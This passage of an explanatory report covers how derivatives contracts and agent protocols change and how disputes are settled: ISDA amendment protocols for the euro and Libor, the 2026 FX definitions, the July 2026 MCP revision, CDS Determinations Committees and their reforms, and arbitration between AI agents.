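| Tags 3012, 3097 and 3098 | The certificate, trial configuration and algorithm behind a trade | In the published standard |
| Testing and certification practices | How to test algorithms and share the results | Released in June 2026 as recommendations |
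| Tags for AI agents | An agent's intent and its role in the trade | Planned as of December 2025 |
| Standards for agent workflows and AI governance | How firms should use and control agents | Still to be written as of June 2026 |

The planned tags for agents are meant to record both what an agent was trying to do and what happened. This record would be useful in a dispute, but an agent's stated intent is only as reliable as the process that produces it, so a firm would need to compare it with the actual trades.

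FIX Trading Community's *Trading & Data* (March 2026) reported that the AI working group had turned to agent workflows after helping to advise Singapore's regulator on AI risk. A-Team Insight's *FIX Trading Community Introduces New Recommended Practices for Algorithm Testing and Certification* reported that by June FIX was inviting members to help write standards for these workflows and for sending FIX messages over protocols designed for AI. In August, Kaye was still calling for industry-led standards on the governance, testing and certification of agents, according to Mondo Visione. He argued that separate rules at each firm would add to the AI risks people already worry about.

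## Changing thousands of existing contracts at once

Changing a term in a ten-year swap is harder than adding a tag to FIX, which doesn't change what anyone owes. Both parties to the swap have to consent, and the same term may appear in contracts between thousands of firms. ISDA handles this with an amendment protocol, a published text that changes the existing contracts between all the firms that sign up to it.

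### One letter per firm

If each of n firms has a contract with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 contracts. A thousand firms would therefore need 499,500 separate amendments to change one term in every contract. With an amendment protocol, each firm sends ISDA a single letter, so the same change takes a thousand letters.

In practice, each firm trades with only some of the others. If n firms have k counterparties each, there are nk/2 contracts, so a thousand firms with 20 counterparties each would need 10,000 amendments. That is still ten times the number of letters, and the two sides' lawyers could argue over each amendment.

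The saving depends on how many firms sign, because a contract changes only if both parties sign. If 800 of the thousand firms sign, the protocol amends 800 × 799/2 = 319,600 contracts, or 64 per cent of the total. The first firm to sign changes no contracts and the 800th changes 799, so firms have little reason to go first but more reason to join as others sign.

### How two letters change a contract

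The Federal Reserve Board's *ISDA Protocol* reprints the text that ISDA wrote in 2020 to replace Libor, an interest rate benchmark that was about to disappear. A firm fills in a standard adherence letter online, signs it and uploads it. The firm cannot add conditions, and ISDA treats a letter that breaks the rules as void. ISDA publishes the letters it accepts, so each firm can see which of its counterparties have signed.

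Two firms have an agreement on the day ISDA accepts the second of their two letters. Their contracts change on that day or on the protocol's effective date, whichever is later. For example, if ISDA accepts firm A's letter in November 2020 and the effective date is 25 January 2021, A's contracts with firm B change on 25 January, or on the day ISDA accepts B's letter if that is later.

| A's counterparty | ISDA accepts its letter | Its contracts with A change |
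|---|---|---|
| B | 11 January 2021 | 25 January 2021 |
| C | 1 March 2021 | 1 March 2021 |
| D | Never | Not under the protocol |

A firm that has signed the protocol cannot withdraw from its agreements with firms that have already signed. It can only give notice, after the effective date, that the protocol will not apply between it and firms that sign later. Two signatories can still exclude a particular contract in writing or renegotiate the new terms afterwards. An investment manager can sign for all its clients or only those it names, so each fund does not have to send its own letter.

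### The euro

ISDA devised this method for the euro, which replaced 11 national currencies on 1 January 1999. Its lawyers feared that a firm losing money on a swap in German marks or French francs would claim that the contract had lost its purpose. English courts had accepted such an argument in 1903 from a man who had rented a flat to watch a coronation procession and refused to pay the balance after the king fell ill and the procession was postponed.

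Jeffrey Golden, by then ISDA's outside counsel, took the idea of matching from the International Court of Justice. A state can accept that court's authority with exceptions, and can sue another state there only to the extent that both have accepted similar terms. Golden's team still had to show that firms that had each written only to ISDA would be bound to one another, since a contract under English law normally needs an offer and an acceptance. They found a precedent in a case about an 1894 yacht race, in which the Satanita sank the Valkyrie II. The owners had no contract with each other, but both had accepted the yacht club's rules, and the Court of Appeal held that this was enough to make one owner compensate the other.

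ISDA published the protocol on 6 May 1998. Contracts between its 1,139 signatories changed at midnight on 31 December, because an earlier change would have disturbed trades still running in the old currencies and a later one would have left a gap. In 2009, ISDA used another protocol to bring its Determinations Committees into existing credit default swaps. The early protocols made the same change to every contract, but in 2012 ISDA added questionnaires so that firms could supply information about themselves and tailor the changes to each relationship. By January 2025, according to ISDA, firms had signed its protocols more than 184,000 times.

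### The end of Libor

Libor was an estimate of the rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. *The end of LIBOR* (2024), by the British regulator, the FCA, says that contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion referred to it at its height. But banks were making few of the loans it was supposed to measure, and some had manipulated it. In 2017 the FCA announced that banks would supply the figures for Libor only until the end of 2021, though the main dollar rates lasted until June 2023.

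Existing swaps had a fallback that required one party to telephone dealers if Libor was unavailable and ask what they thought the rate would have been. In *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, O'Malia (2021) argued that dealers would almost certainly refuse to answer once Libor had gone for good. O'Malia is ISDA's chief executive and was promoting the protocol, but his prediction seems plausible because dealers would have had little reason to keep providing estimates for years without pay.

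The protocol replaced dollar Libor with SOFR, a rate based on actual overnight loans secured by US government bonds. Libor was usually higher because it included the risk of lending to a bank, so the protocol adds a fixed spread, which for three-month Libor is 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR compounds to 4 per cent a year over a quarter, the new rate is 4.26161 per cent. The parties used to know the amount of a Libor payment at the start of the period, but now they learn it two business days before the money is due.

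#### Why firms signed

In a two-week period before the protocol opened on 23 October 2020, 257 firms signed it (ISDA, 2020), so nobody had to be visibly first. O'Malia counted more than 5,900 signatories on 14 January 2021. ISDA's *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives* (2021) reported more than 12,000 by 25 January, when the protocol took effect, so about half had signed in the last eleven days.

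Regulators had pressed firms to sign. Edwin Schooling Latter of the FCA told them in July 2020 that signing would satisfy their legal duty to plan for the loss of a benchmark. Firms with large exposures that refused could expect "serious questions from our supervisors", according to A-Team Insight. JD Supra's *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol* noted that clients could also expect their dealers to ask them to sign. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from the effects of the deadline and the growing list of signatories. The FCA's warning cannot be the whole explanation, because it applied to firms the FCA regulated and the signatories came from nearly 80 jurisdictions.

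*Isda fallback protocol sees healthy take-up* listed Blackstone and Citadel among the large firms that had not adopted the protocol by its effective date. The protocol's uniform terms were easy to adopt but did not suit every contract equally well. A firm could have a financial reason to wait or negotiate separately, because the fixed spread might differ from the market gap between Libor and SOFR. Fieldfisher's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol* estimated that a difference of about 0.09 percentage points could shift $4.5 million from one side of a position to the other. A $1 billion swap with five years to run, for example, would produce a shift of that size.

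#### What happened to the others

Firms that did not sign could still negotiate new terms one contract at a time. For those that did nothing, the outcome depended largely on which law governed the contract.

The US Congress passed a law in March 2022 for contracts that had no workable replacement for dollar Libor. The law nullified any clause that relied on polling banks. On the first London banking day after 30 June 2023, the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) moved derivatives without a workable replacement to the same rate as in ISDA's protocol. Some commenters asked for exceptions so that a swap hedging a particular bond would move to the same rate as the bond. The Board refused because exceptions would make the rule harder to apply, and pointed out that the parties could still agree on another rate.

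For old contracts under English law, the FCA required Libor's administrator to keep publishing a "synthetic" dollar rate, calculated by formula, until 30 September 2024. This gave the parties another 15 months to renegotiate but did not give them a permanent replacement rate.

So the American firms that had held out ended up with much the same terms as those that had signed. They had taken a risk, since Congress acted more than a year after the protocol took effect. But a firm that expects a similar law next time has less reason to sign early. By February 2025 the protocol had 16,336 parties, and ISDA had left it open to new ones.

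### Leaving old contracts alone

Most revisions to standard terms are less urgent and apply only to new trades. In March 2026 ISDA (2026) and EMTA, the trade association for emerging markets, published new definitions for currency derivatives to replace a set from 1998. The start date is 22 November 2027, which gives firms 20 months to update their templates and software.

Simmons & Simmons' *The 2026 FX Definitions* (2026) explains that no amendment protocol is planned for existing trades, so two firms that want to move them to the new definitions must agree to do so themselves. Each new trade normally uses the version of the definitions in force on the day the parties make it. Suppose two banks agree one currency trade on Friday 19 November 2027 and another on the following Monday. If a payment system then breaks down, the Monday trade has standard terms for what happens next, but the Friday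 trade probably does not, because the 1998 definitions have none for trades in which the parties actually exchange the currencies.

In *ISDA and EMTA release 2026 FX Definitions* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects old trades to move to the new definitions by the end of 2028. Firms can take this slower route because the 1998 definitions will still work, whereas a Libor swap would have had no clear interest rate without Libor. Many currency trades also last only weeks or months, so they will end before anyone needs to amend them.

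For many firms, the messaging service they use will determine which definitions apply to new trades. Swift, a network that banks use to send each other confirmations, is expected to drop the 1998 definitions on the start date. Trades confirmed through Swift will then use the new text automatically, according to CMS's *ISDA and EMTA Publish Revised Definitions for FX Derivatives Market*.

FIX's numbered versions and extension packs also let old and new message formats coexist. A broker whose clients use different versions has to support several or translate between them. That costs money, but an order sent in an old format can create the same obligation as one sent in a new one.

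### The July 2026 revision of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools and data, changed more abruptly. Its maintainers locked the text of a new version on 21 May 2026, gave developers ten weeks to test it and released it on 28 July. MCP's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) says the new version breaks existing software.

Under the old version, an agent's software and a server first exchanged messages to open a session. The server could issue a session number, which every later request had to include. The new version has no sessions. Each request contains everything needed to process it, so any of a company's servers can answer. If an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server gives the basket an identifier, and the agent includes that identifier in each later request.

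Each request also states which version of MCP it uses. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the agent's software can try again with one of them. Developers can also set the software to connect only if the server supports a particular version.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy on removing features before this revision. Now a feature normally has to remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal, although an exception shortens this to 90 days. Twelve months is far longer than an agent needs to translate a document, but much shorter than the term of a ten-year swap.

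Changes to MCP don't require anyone's signature and don't alter any contract. In Eberhardt and Habiba's example of an airline booking hotel rooms, suppose the hotel commits to 40 rooms at $120 each and upgrades its software the next day. The airline's agent may need an update before it can ask about the booking, but the hotel still owes the rooms at that price. It would need the airline's consent to charge $130, whichever version of MCP either side used.

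A change of format can still prevent a promise from being kept. If the airline may cancel until noon, but the upgraded server can no longer read its cancellation message, the airline may lose a right it has paid for. A contract between the two companies could prevent this by providing another way to give notice, such as email, and by requiring each side to support the old format until existing bookings have ended.

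### When a company replaces the model

A company may also replace the AI model behind its agent while a contract is in force. The sample request in MCP's release announcement names an application and its version, but not the model it uses, so the other side might be unable to tell from the messages that the model had changed.

Replacing a model should not release the company from its promises, just as a bank remains bound by a swap after the trader who agreed it resigns. If a discount appears only in the old model's conversation history, the new model may refuse to honour it, so the company should keep its commitments in an external record that the new model can read. Explicit identifiers like MCP's basket number make such a record easier to keep.

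Whether the other side should have a say depends on what it bargained for. A customer who buys a translation that must pass an agreed test has little reason to care which model produces it. An insurer has more reason, because its premium depends on how often the model fails. Hua and colleagues' formula gave a premium of $6 for a $100 job. If a new model failed twice as often, the right premium would be $12, and an insurer that had promised a year's cover at the old price would lose money. It would want notice of the change and a right to adjust the premium. Banks protect themselves similarly when they reserve the right to end their trades with a hedge fund if a particular manager leaves.

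A contract should let the customer leave over a model change only if the new model fails a test that both sides chose at the start. The algorithm certificates that FIX recommends could serve as a template. If any change were enough, and the supplier updated its model every three months, a customer with a one-year contract would get several chances to escape a bargain that had turned out badly.

The closest parallel with Libor arises when a developer withdraws a model that contracts name. Thousands of companies could then have contracts that refer to a model that no longer exists, and an amendment protocol could add the same fallback to all of them. A clause requiring the parties to agree on a successor later would have the same weakness as the old Libor clause, because one side may have reason to refuse. The fallback could instead name a successor in advance, require it to pass the agreed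 test, and end the contract without penalty if the successor fails.

Such a fallback would be harder to write than ISDA's. Libor and SOFR are both interest rates, so a fixed spread could offset most of the average difference between them. Two models can differ in accuracy, how they negotiate and the mistakes they make, and no single price adjustment would cover all of those differences.

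## Who decides disputes

Two firms can amend a contract only if both agree. They also need a way to settle disagreements, such as over what a trade is worth or whether a default has happened. In derivatives, the methods range from a calculation by one party alone to a public trial. For credit default swaps, the industry has set up panels of firms that decide for the whole market.

### From the dealer's desk to the courtroom

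The most private method leaves the decision to one of the parties. An ISDA contract usually names a calculation agent, which works out payments and makes other routine decisions about a trade. In early credit default swaps, according to Awrey, the agent was normally the dealer. A client that disagreed could refer the decision to an independent third party, but this was typically another dealer. The arrangement is quick and cheap, and it causes little trouble when the agent only has to apply a formula to a published rate. It works less well when the answer depends on judgement, because the agent may gain from one answer.

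Asking several dealers for prices reduces this problem. Under the 1992 Master Agreement, the parties could choose to value terminated trades by asking four leading dealers what replacing the trades would cost. If the quotes are $9.0 million, $9.3 million, $9.4 million and $10.5 million, the innocent party discards the highest and lowest and averages the other two to get $9.35 million, so one odd quote has little effect. But the method needs at least three quotes, and dealers are least willing to quote in the kind of crisis that makes firms fail. The 2002 edition also allows models and other market data, as long as the innocent party's procedures are commercially reasonable. The innocent party can therefore finish the calculation when nobody will quote, but the defaulter has more to dispute.

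Daily collateral calls give firms many more chances to disagree about what their trades are worth. Under the English-law annex, if A demands $1.3 million and B accepts only $0.9 million, B must transfer the $0.9 million while they argue about the rest. If talks fail, they ask dealers to price the disputed trades.

Arbitration takes the decision away from the parties and their fellow dealers but keeps it private. ISDA publishes model arbitration clauses that firms can use in place of the printed clause, which sends disputes to the English or New York courts. One of the model clauses names P.R.I.M.E. Finance, a body in The Hague that opened in 2012 with a panel of judges, lawyers and market specialists. Jeffrey Golden, who helped draft the Code of SWAPS, was among its founders. Arbitration is most attractive when the other side's assets are in a country that doesn't readily enforce foreign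 court judgments, because more than 170 countries have signed a convention on enforcing arbitral awards. Its weakness is that awards bind only the parties and usually stay confidential, so they give little guidance to other firms that later dispute the same clause.

A court judgment is public, and other firms can rely on it. That is useful when most of the market has signed the same terms, but it also makes a bad judgment more dangerous. John Biggins's *‘Targeted Touchdown’ and ‘Partial Liftoff’* (2011) describes the industry's position as a paradox. The leading firms promoted standard contracts to avoid unforeseen legal interruptions, and they have rarely sued one another given the size of the market, which had a notional amount of $648 trillion at the end of 2011. Yet the system they built is highly legalistic, because they also wanted to be sure they could enforce the contracts, which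 ultimately requires a judge.

Biggins uses the term "interpretative interference" for the risk that a national court will give a final reading of a standard text that contradicts its drafters' reading. The drafters may have had no chance to influence the judge. ISDA intervened in the English Lehman litigation to try to get its view heard in time. The low number of lawsuits is hard to interpret, though. The contract may be so clear that firms have little to argue about, or clients may decide that a disputed payment isn't worth fighting over with a bank they will soon need again.

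### Credit default swaps and the need for one answer

A credit default swap (CDS) works much like insurance on a company's or government's debt, except that the buyer need not own the debt. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or a forced restructuring of its debt. In Awrey's example, a $10 million contract refers to bonds that have fallen to 70 cents on the dollar, so the seller pays 30 per cent of $10 million, or $3 million.

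Before 2009 each pair of firms had to agree that a credit event had happened, and they often didn't. This was especially awkward for dealers with offsetting contracts. Suppose a dealer has bought $10 million of protection from one fund and sold the same amount to another, and the bonds fall to 30 cents on the dollar. If both contracts pay out, the dealer receives $7 million and pays $7 million. But if one arbitrator finds a credit event under the contract the dealer sold and another finds none under the contract it bought, the dealer loses $7 million on a position that was supposed to carry no risk. A clearing house would face the same danger on every trade it guaranteed.

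Firms also had trouble settling the contracts. Most early ones required the buyer to hand over bonds in return for their full face value. This became difficult once the contracts covered more debt than existed. By the time the car parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, Awrey reports, CDS on its debt exceeded the debt by nearly 13 to 1. Buyers competing for bonds could push the price far above what creditors would eventually recover. Cash settlement avoids this problem, but the parties then need a price for bonds that hardly trade.

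ISDA began running auctions to set that price, and first used one for a CDS on a single company after Dura Operating Corp. failed in 2006. But each auction covered only the firms that had signed up to it. The Big Bang Protocol of April 2009 added the auction and a new decision-making body, the Determinations Committee (DC), to existing contracts. ISDA says it created the committees to allow a standard auction and to make central clearing possible. Both require the same answer for every contract on a given borrower.

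### Who sits and how they vote

There are five regional committees, each with up to ten voting dealers and up to five voting investors. Clearing houses attend without a vote. A firm may not send someone responsible for its CDS business, such as a trader or salesperson. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists seven banks and three investment firms (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO) as voters in every region from 29 April 2026, and Mizuho as a voter in all regions except Australia and New Zealand.

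A committee needs 80 per cent of the votes to decide that a credit event has or hasn't occurred. ISDA (2012) explained that this means 12 out of 15 votes on a full committee, and defended the threshold as a safeguard against domination by either buyers or sellers of protection. On a committee of eleven, the threshold is nine votes, so the eight dealers need the support of at least one of the three investors, and any three firms can block a decision.

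If the committee falls short of 80 per cent, the question goes to external review by independent experts. Under the original rules, two of the three reviewers could decide the matter if no more than 60 per cent of members had backed one answer, but it took all three to overturn a larger majority. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) allows review of whether a credit event has occurred, whether to skip the auction, and which bonds firms may deliver in it. The procedure is still in use. Arnold's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) describes a panel's ruling of 15 December 2025 on when a restructuring counts as a credit event.

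The committees also control which questions they hear. Any eligible firm can submit one anonymously, but two voting members must agree to take it up by the end of the second business day. According to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules*, questions from clearing houses about companies whose CDS they clear have bypassed this step since September 2012. The committee may also refuse a dispute that concerns only two firms.

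### How the auction sets the payout

After most credit events, the committee calls an auction. In the first round, dealers quote prices at which they would buy and sell the borrower's bonds, and these quotes give a provisional price. Dealers also submit requests from firms that want to buy or sell actual bonds, which show whether firms want to sell more bonds than they want to buy, or the reverse. In the second round, firms bid for the difference.

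Suppose firms want to sell $300 million of bonds through the auction and buy $180 million. That leaves $120 million to place.

| Bid, cents on the dollar | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 30 | $40 million | $90 million |
| 28 | $60 million | $150 million |

The administrators work down from the highest bid until they have placed the full $120 million, which happens at 28 cents on the dollar. If that bid is within the auction's price limits, every bond in the auction is sold at 28 cents, and every CDS on the borrower pays the remaining 72 cents. A buyer with $10 million of protection receives $7.2 million, whether or not it took part in the auction.

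Awrey cites research by Mikhail Chernov and colleagues that found auctions undervalued bonds by 6 per cent on average. If the bonds in Awrey's $10 million example were really worth 70 cents on the dollar, an error of that size would lower the price to 65.8 cents and raise the payout from $3 million to $3.42 million. Sellers of protection pay this money to buyers, so a dealer bidding in the auction may care more about its swaps than about the bonds.

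### Greece, 2012

The committees' best-known case tested how literally they would read the contract. Greece was negotiating the largest government debt restructuring in history, and politicians had hoped to keep it voluntary. A restructuring is a credit event only if it binds all holders of the debt, so a voluntary exchange does not qualify, even if creditors accept heavy losses under pressure.

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
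|---|---|
| 23 February | Greece passed a law allowing a majority of holders to change the terms of its Greek-law bonds for everyone |
| 1 March | The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa ruled unanimously that no credit event had yet occurred |
| 9 March | Greece announced that it would use the law to bind holders who had refused its offer, and the committee ruled unanimously that this was a credit event |
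| 12 March | Greece replaced the Greek-law bonds |
| 19 March | The auction set a price of 21.5 cents |

The committee's two answers both follow from the text, although they look inconsistent. Greece gave itself the power to bind the minority in February but did not use it until March. Awrey finds it striking that the answer came from fifteen people representing private financial institutions rather than from a court, a parliament or the international lenders managing the crisis.

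At 21.5 cents, sellers owed 78.5 per cent of the protection they had sold. After each firm had offset its purchases against its sales, about $3.2 billion of protection remained, so sellers paid roughly $2.5 billion. The process took ten days from the second ruling. After Lehman's failure, the English courts took more than three years to settle the meaning of one clause.

The payout also matched what bondholders had lost, but partly by luck. By the day of the auction, investors had exchanged almost all the old bonds, so firms had to use the new ones. For every €100 of old bonds, investors had received new Greek bonds with a face value of €31.50 and €15 in notes from the euro area's rescue fund. At 21.5 cents on the euro, the new bonds were worth about €6.80, which brought the package to about €21.80, close to the auction price. If Greece had offered €25 of new bonds with interest high enough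 for them to trade at face value, investors would have lost €75 and their CDS would have paid nothing.

ISDA's 2014 definitions dealt with this for government debt by letting a buyer deliver the whole package that replaced an old bond. The rule does not yet cover European companies' debt. In April 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), which oversees the rules, discussed extending it to them after the restructuring of the packaging group Ardagh. The committee also discussed whether to rewrite the definition of a restructuring, which some members thought unnecessary because a fair payout would make the exact timing of the trigger matter less. In July it asked a technical group to consider the extension for all European companies and possibly for North American ones.

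### Ruling on one's own contracts

Awrey compares the dealers on these committees to referees who bet on their own matches. The dealers that vote are also parties to the vast majority of CDS contracts. If a bank has bought $500 million more protection than it has sold on a company whose bonds trade at 40 cents on the dollar, it gains $300 million when the committee finds a credit event. Outsiders can't see the bank's position, so they can't tell whether it voted on the merits. They also can't easily switch to a different contract, because almost everyone else uses this one.

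He supports the argument with the history of Libor, a benchmark interest rate that the market has since abandoned. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, oversaw the rate and relied on estimates from a panel of banks without verifying them. Those banks held huge positions whose value depended on the rate. For the dollar rate, the administrators took estimates from 16 banks, discarded the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight. If one of those eight banks raised its estimate by 0.02 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, the average rose by 0.0025 points. On a $10 billion position, that was worth $62,500 over three months. Some traders got several banks to move their estimates in the same direction, which could bring a larger gain.

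Between June 2012 and the time Awrey wrote, regulators had fined at least ten panel banks about $6.3 billion for fraud and manipulation involving Libor and other benchmarks. There had long been concerns about Libor's integrity, but switching to another benchmark was costly, so the banks could exploit Libor's weaknesses without driving users away.

Committee members have incentives similar to those of the Libor banks, but less opportunity to act on them. A Libor estimate was one bank's opinion about a loan it often hadn't taken, so a false figure was hard to detect. A Determinations Committee mostly applies a contract to public documents, and it publishes the votes. A bank also can't get the answer it wants by acting alone, because it needs 80 per cent of the committee or a favourable external review. The threshold is a weaker safeguard if most of the dealers have the same interest, as they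 might after selling protection to the same hedge funds. Awrey shows that the committees are open to Libor-style abuse, but he has no evidence comparable to the Libor fines that it has taken place.

The case for the committees rests on knowledge, speed and uniformity. The people who understand CDS contracts mostly work for firms that trade them, and a panel of outsiders might take longer or make more mistakes. ISDA points out that without a common decision, counterparties reached different conclusions about the same event. These are strong arguments for a central body but weaker ones for filling it with interested parties, since external reviewers who have no stake in the hardest cases already decide them.

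ISDA made some concessions to the critics. In 2012 the committees began publishing statements after their meetings. In January 2016 a new schedule to the rules required member firms to have written policies on their committee work and to keep records of who took part. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* welcomed ISDA's plan to tighten its standards and called the committee a "quasi-legal authority" of growing importance. Such policies can stop a trader from telling a colleague on the committee how to vote, but that colleague still works for a bank with money at stake.

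### Defaults made to order

An honest committee can still produce an absurd result if somebody arranges the facts to suit the contract. GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought credit protection on Hovnanian, an American housebuilder that could pay its debts. In late 2017 GSO offered Hovnanian cheap refinancing, and in return Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1.04 million on bonds held by its own subsidiary. No outside lender would lose anything, but the missed payment would count as a credit event.

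The deal also raised the likely payout. Hovnanian issued a long-dated bond with such low interest that it was bound to trade far below face value. Since buyers of protection can deliver the cheapest eligible bond, the new bond would pull down the auction price. If the cheapest bond were worth 50 cents on the dollar instead of 90, a $10 million contract would pay $5 million instead of $1 million.

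Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued in January 2018. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, warned that manufactured credit events might be market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May. GSO and Solus settled at the end of that month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before the grace period ended, so the committee never had to declare a credit event.

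ISDA responded in 2019 with a supplement to the CDS definitions. A missed payment now counts only if it results from or causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. ISDA also changed how firms count the principal of some bonds issued well below face value. The committees amended their rules to match on 27 January 2020, and ISDA used an amendment protocol to apply the new test to existing trades.

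The new test would probably have defeated the Hovnanian scheme, but it gives the committee more to decide. Under the old text, members only had to establish that a borrower owed money and hadn't paid. Now they may also have to decide why it didn't pay and whether its finances got worse. This gives more discretion to people with a financial interest in the answer, so their independence matters more than it did in 2009.

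### Reforms since 2023

In December 2023, ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the Determinations Committees. The review covered their function, governance and membership, but ISDA's *DC Review Report* (2024) records that Linklaters was told not to examine the substance of past decisions or the auction. Linklaters could therefore recommend a better structure, but not test whether conflicts of interest had affected any vote.

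Boston Consulting Group then consulted market participants on the recommendations. ISDA (2024) reported broad support for a separate governance body, for publishing more about decisions and for adding up to three independent members, though a significant minority objected to some proposals. On a committee of 15, three independent members would hold a fifth of the votes, so the other 12 could still reach 80 per cent without them, but only if all 12 agreed.

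#### Separating the rule-makers from the judges

The committees used to amend their own rules. In July 2025 they gave that power to a new Governance Committee, which may not take part in decisions about credit events. ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025) proposed a body of 15 to 20 members, with up to ten from dealers, five from investors and five from clearing houses and other infrastructure firms. A rule change needs an 80 per cent vote. ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) adds that the market must have at least 30 days to comment first.

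The two bodies have separate jobs but share many members. Of the 11 firms that vote on credit events in most regions, eight are also on the Governance Committee's July 2026 membership list. That list has 18 firms, eight of them banks. If all 18 vote, a rule change needs 15 votes, so any four firms can block it.

In October 2025 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) nevertheless voted for a more radical change than the 2024 recommendation. It told ISDA to seek a new administrator on the premise that the process would evolve to "generally remove market participant decision making". Members left the new arrangement undefined so that bidders could suggest ideas.

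In November, ISDA invited independent regulated firms to bid for the role of administrator, and in June 2026 it announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence had won. S&P Global also has a seat on the Governance Committee, although ISDA had said that a group without infrastructure firms would draw up the criteria. The administrator runs the website, distributes questions and publishes results, but doesn't vote on credit events.

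The move to deciders from outside the market still needs approval. Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026), published in July, states that S&P's appointment approves no structural change and that any such change needs a public consultation and a supermajority. ISDA's general counsel, Katherine Tew Darras, was premature in describing the move as one of the "agreed structural changes". The October vote set a direction, but the firms that would lose their votes on credit events can still help to block the change.

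#### The March 2026 drafts

Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2026) contains three less ambitious changes. The first would make committees automatically accept most questions about companies that a clearing house covers or that belong to a CDS index. Members could still dismiss a question by supermajority, but only for listed reasons, such as a lack of information. This would stop firms from quietly avoiding inconvenient cases. Members of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee worried in February that news of an accepted question could move the market, which would give traders a reason to submit weak ones. Some committee members also thought a list of the top 1,000 borrowers in each region was too broad.

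The second draft says only that a committee "will seek to publish" the key factors behind its answer, although in October the Governance Committee wanted to require adequate reasons for every material decision. Published explanations would omit dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them, and would not attribute views to particular firms. Even so, a short explanation would help others predict the next case, which is one of the main benefits of a court judgment. Omitting dissents would make it harder to judge how close the argument was.

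The third draft would let a committee change certain rules for a case it is already hearing, by an 80 per cent vote and usually after seven days of public comment. This would help if, for example, a deadline fell on an unexpected market holiday. But the permitted subjects also include anything whose resolution would be "in the general interest of the market". ISDA's 2025 plan barred the Governance Committee from changing rules in ways that could affect live credit events, but the draft would give a similar power to the firms with the most immediate interest in the outcome.

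The Governance Committee approved all three drafts for consultation in April. In July it also ordered a draft on confidential documents, because the terms of many private loans aren't public and a committee may be unable to decide a case without seeing them. A firm that wanted to read the documents before an auction might have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

| Change | Position in late October 2026 |
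|---|---|
| Separate Governance Committee | In force since 22 July 2025 |
| Automatic acceptance, published reasons and changes during live cases | Drafts; comments were due by 30 May 2026 |
| Use of confidential documents | Governance Committee ordered a draft in July 2026 |
| S&P Global as administrator | Handover planned for autumn 2026, subject to conditions |
| Deciders who are not market participants | Aim since October 2025; no rule approved as of July 2026 |

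On 26 October 2026, the committees' website still listed the drafts as out for comment and gave no outcome for the Governance Committee's September meeting, so trading firms appear to be deciding credit events under much the same rules as before.

### Disputes between AI agents

The Legal Context Protocol, which is meant for deals between agents, comes from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the legal technology company Integra Ledger. The AAA administers private arbitration, but individual arbitrators decide the cases, and they have authority only over parties that have agreed to arbitrate. An agent can't agree to this on its own account. Its principal must have authorised it to agree, or have accepted arbitration in a framework contract with the other company.

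To decide whether the airline in Eberhardt and Habiba's example owes the hotel anything, an arbitrator would need a reliable record of which companies the agents represented, which version of the terms each approval covered, how much the airline's agent had authority to spend and whether the hotel set the rooms aside. Messages alone might show which version each approval covered. Sharma's PACT format would record more of these facts, and a legal record attached to each contract could add the governing law and choice of forum that PACT leaves out.

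A conventional hearing would cost far more than an $8 job is worth. Agents' principals may therefore leave small disputes to an automatic test, as PACT does for software, or to an AI model, and keep human arbitrators for large sums. They could also group similar claims. If a translation agent makes the same mistake in 5,000 jobs at $8 each, $40,000 is at stake, and one hearing could settle the question the claims share.

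PACT's arbiters have their own money at stake, but their incentives differ from those in the conflict of interest that Awrey criticises. A bank with a large CDS position profits from a particular answer, whether or not it is right. An arbiter who forfeits a deposit for a bad decision has a reason to be careful, provided that somebody can tell which decisions were bad. If the scheme only penalises arbiters who vote against the majority, they will try to guess what the others think, and a well-funded party could win by controlling enough of them.

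Insurance for agents may create a closer equivalent to a credit event. Suppose underwriters have covered thousands of jobs against the failure of one widely used model, and the model starts making errors that its developer calls a change in behaviour. Separate arbitrators could disagree about whether this counts as a failure, so an underwriter might have to pay claims that its reinsurer rejects, much like the dealer caught between two swaps. A common panel would prevent that. The people who best understood the model would probably work for its developer, insurers or large customers, so whoever set up the panel would have to decide at the outset whether to let them vote or only give evidence.

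## What governments supply and what they ask in return

An arbitrator can rule that an insolvent company owes money, but national insolvency law determines how much the creditor receives. Close-out netting depends heavily on that law, because it improves one creditor's position at the expense of others who never signed the contract. Many governments have changed their laws to make netting enforceable, and regulators have lowered the capital that banks need for netted trades. They have asked for much in return, including central clearing, collateral, trade reports and a short delay before anyone can terminate contracts with a failing bank.

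### Netting statutes and legal opinions

In many countries a liquidator may keep an insolvent company's profitable contracts and reject the rest, which lawyers call cherry-picking. To prevent this, the ISDA contract treats all trades between two companies as a single agreement. Without a statute that upholds this term, a court might hold that the companies cannot contract out of insolvency law.

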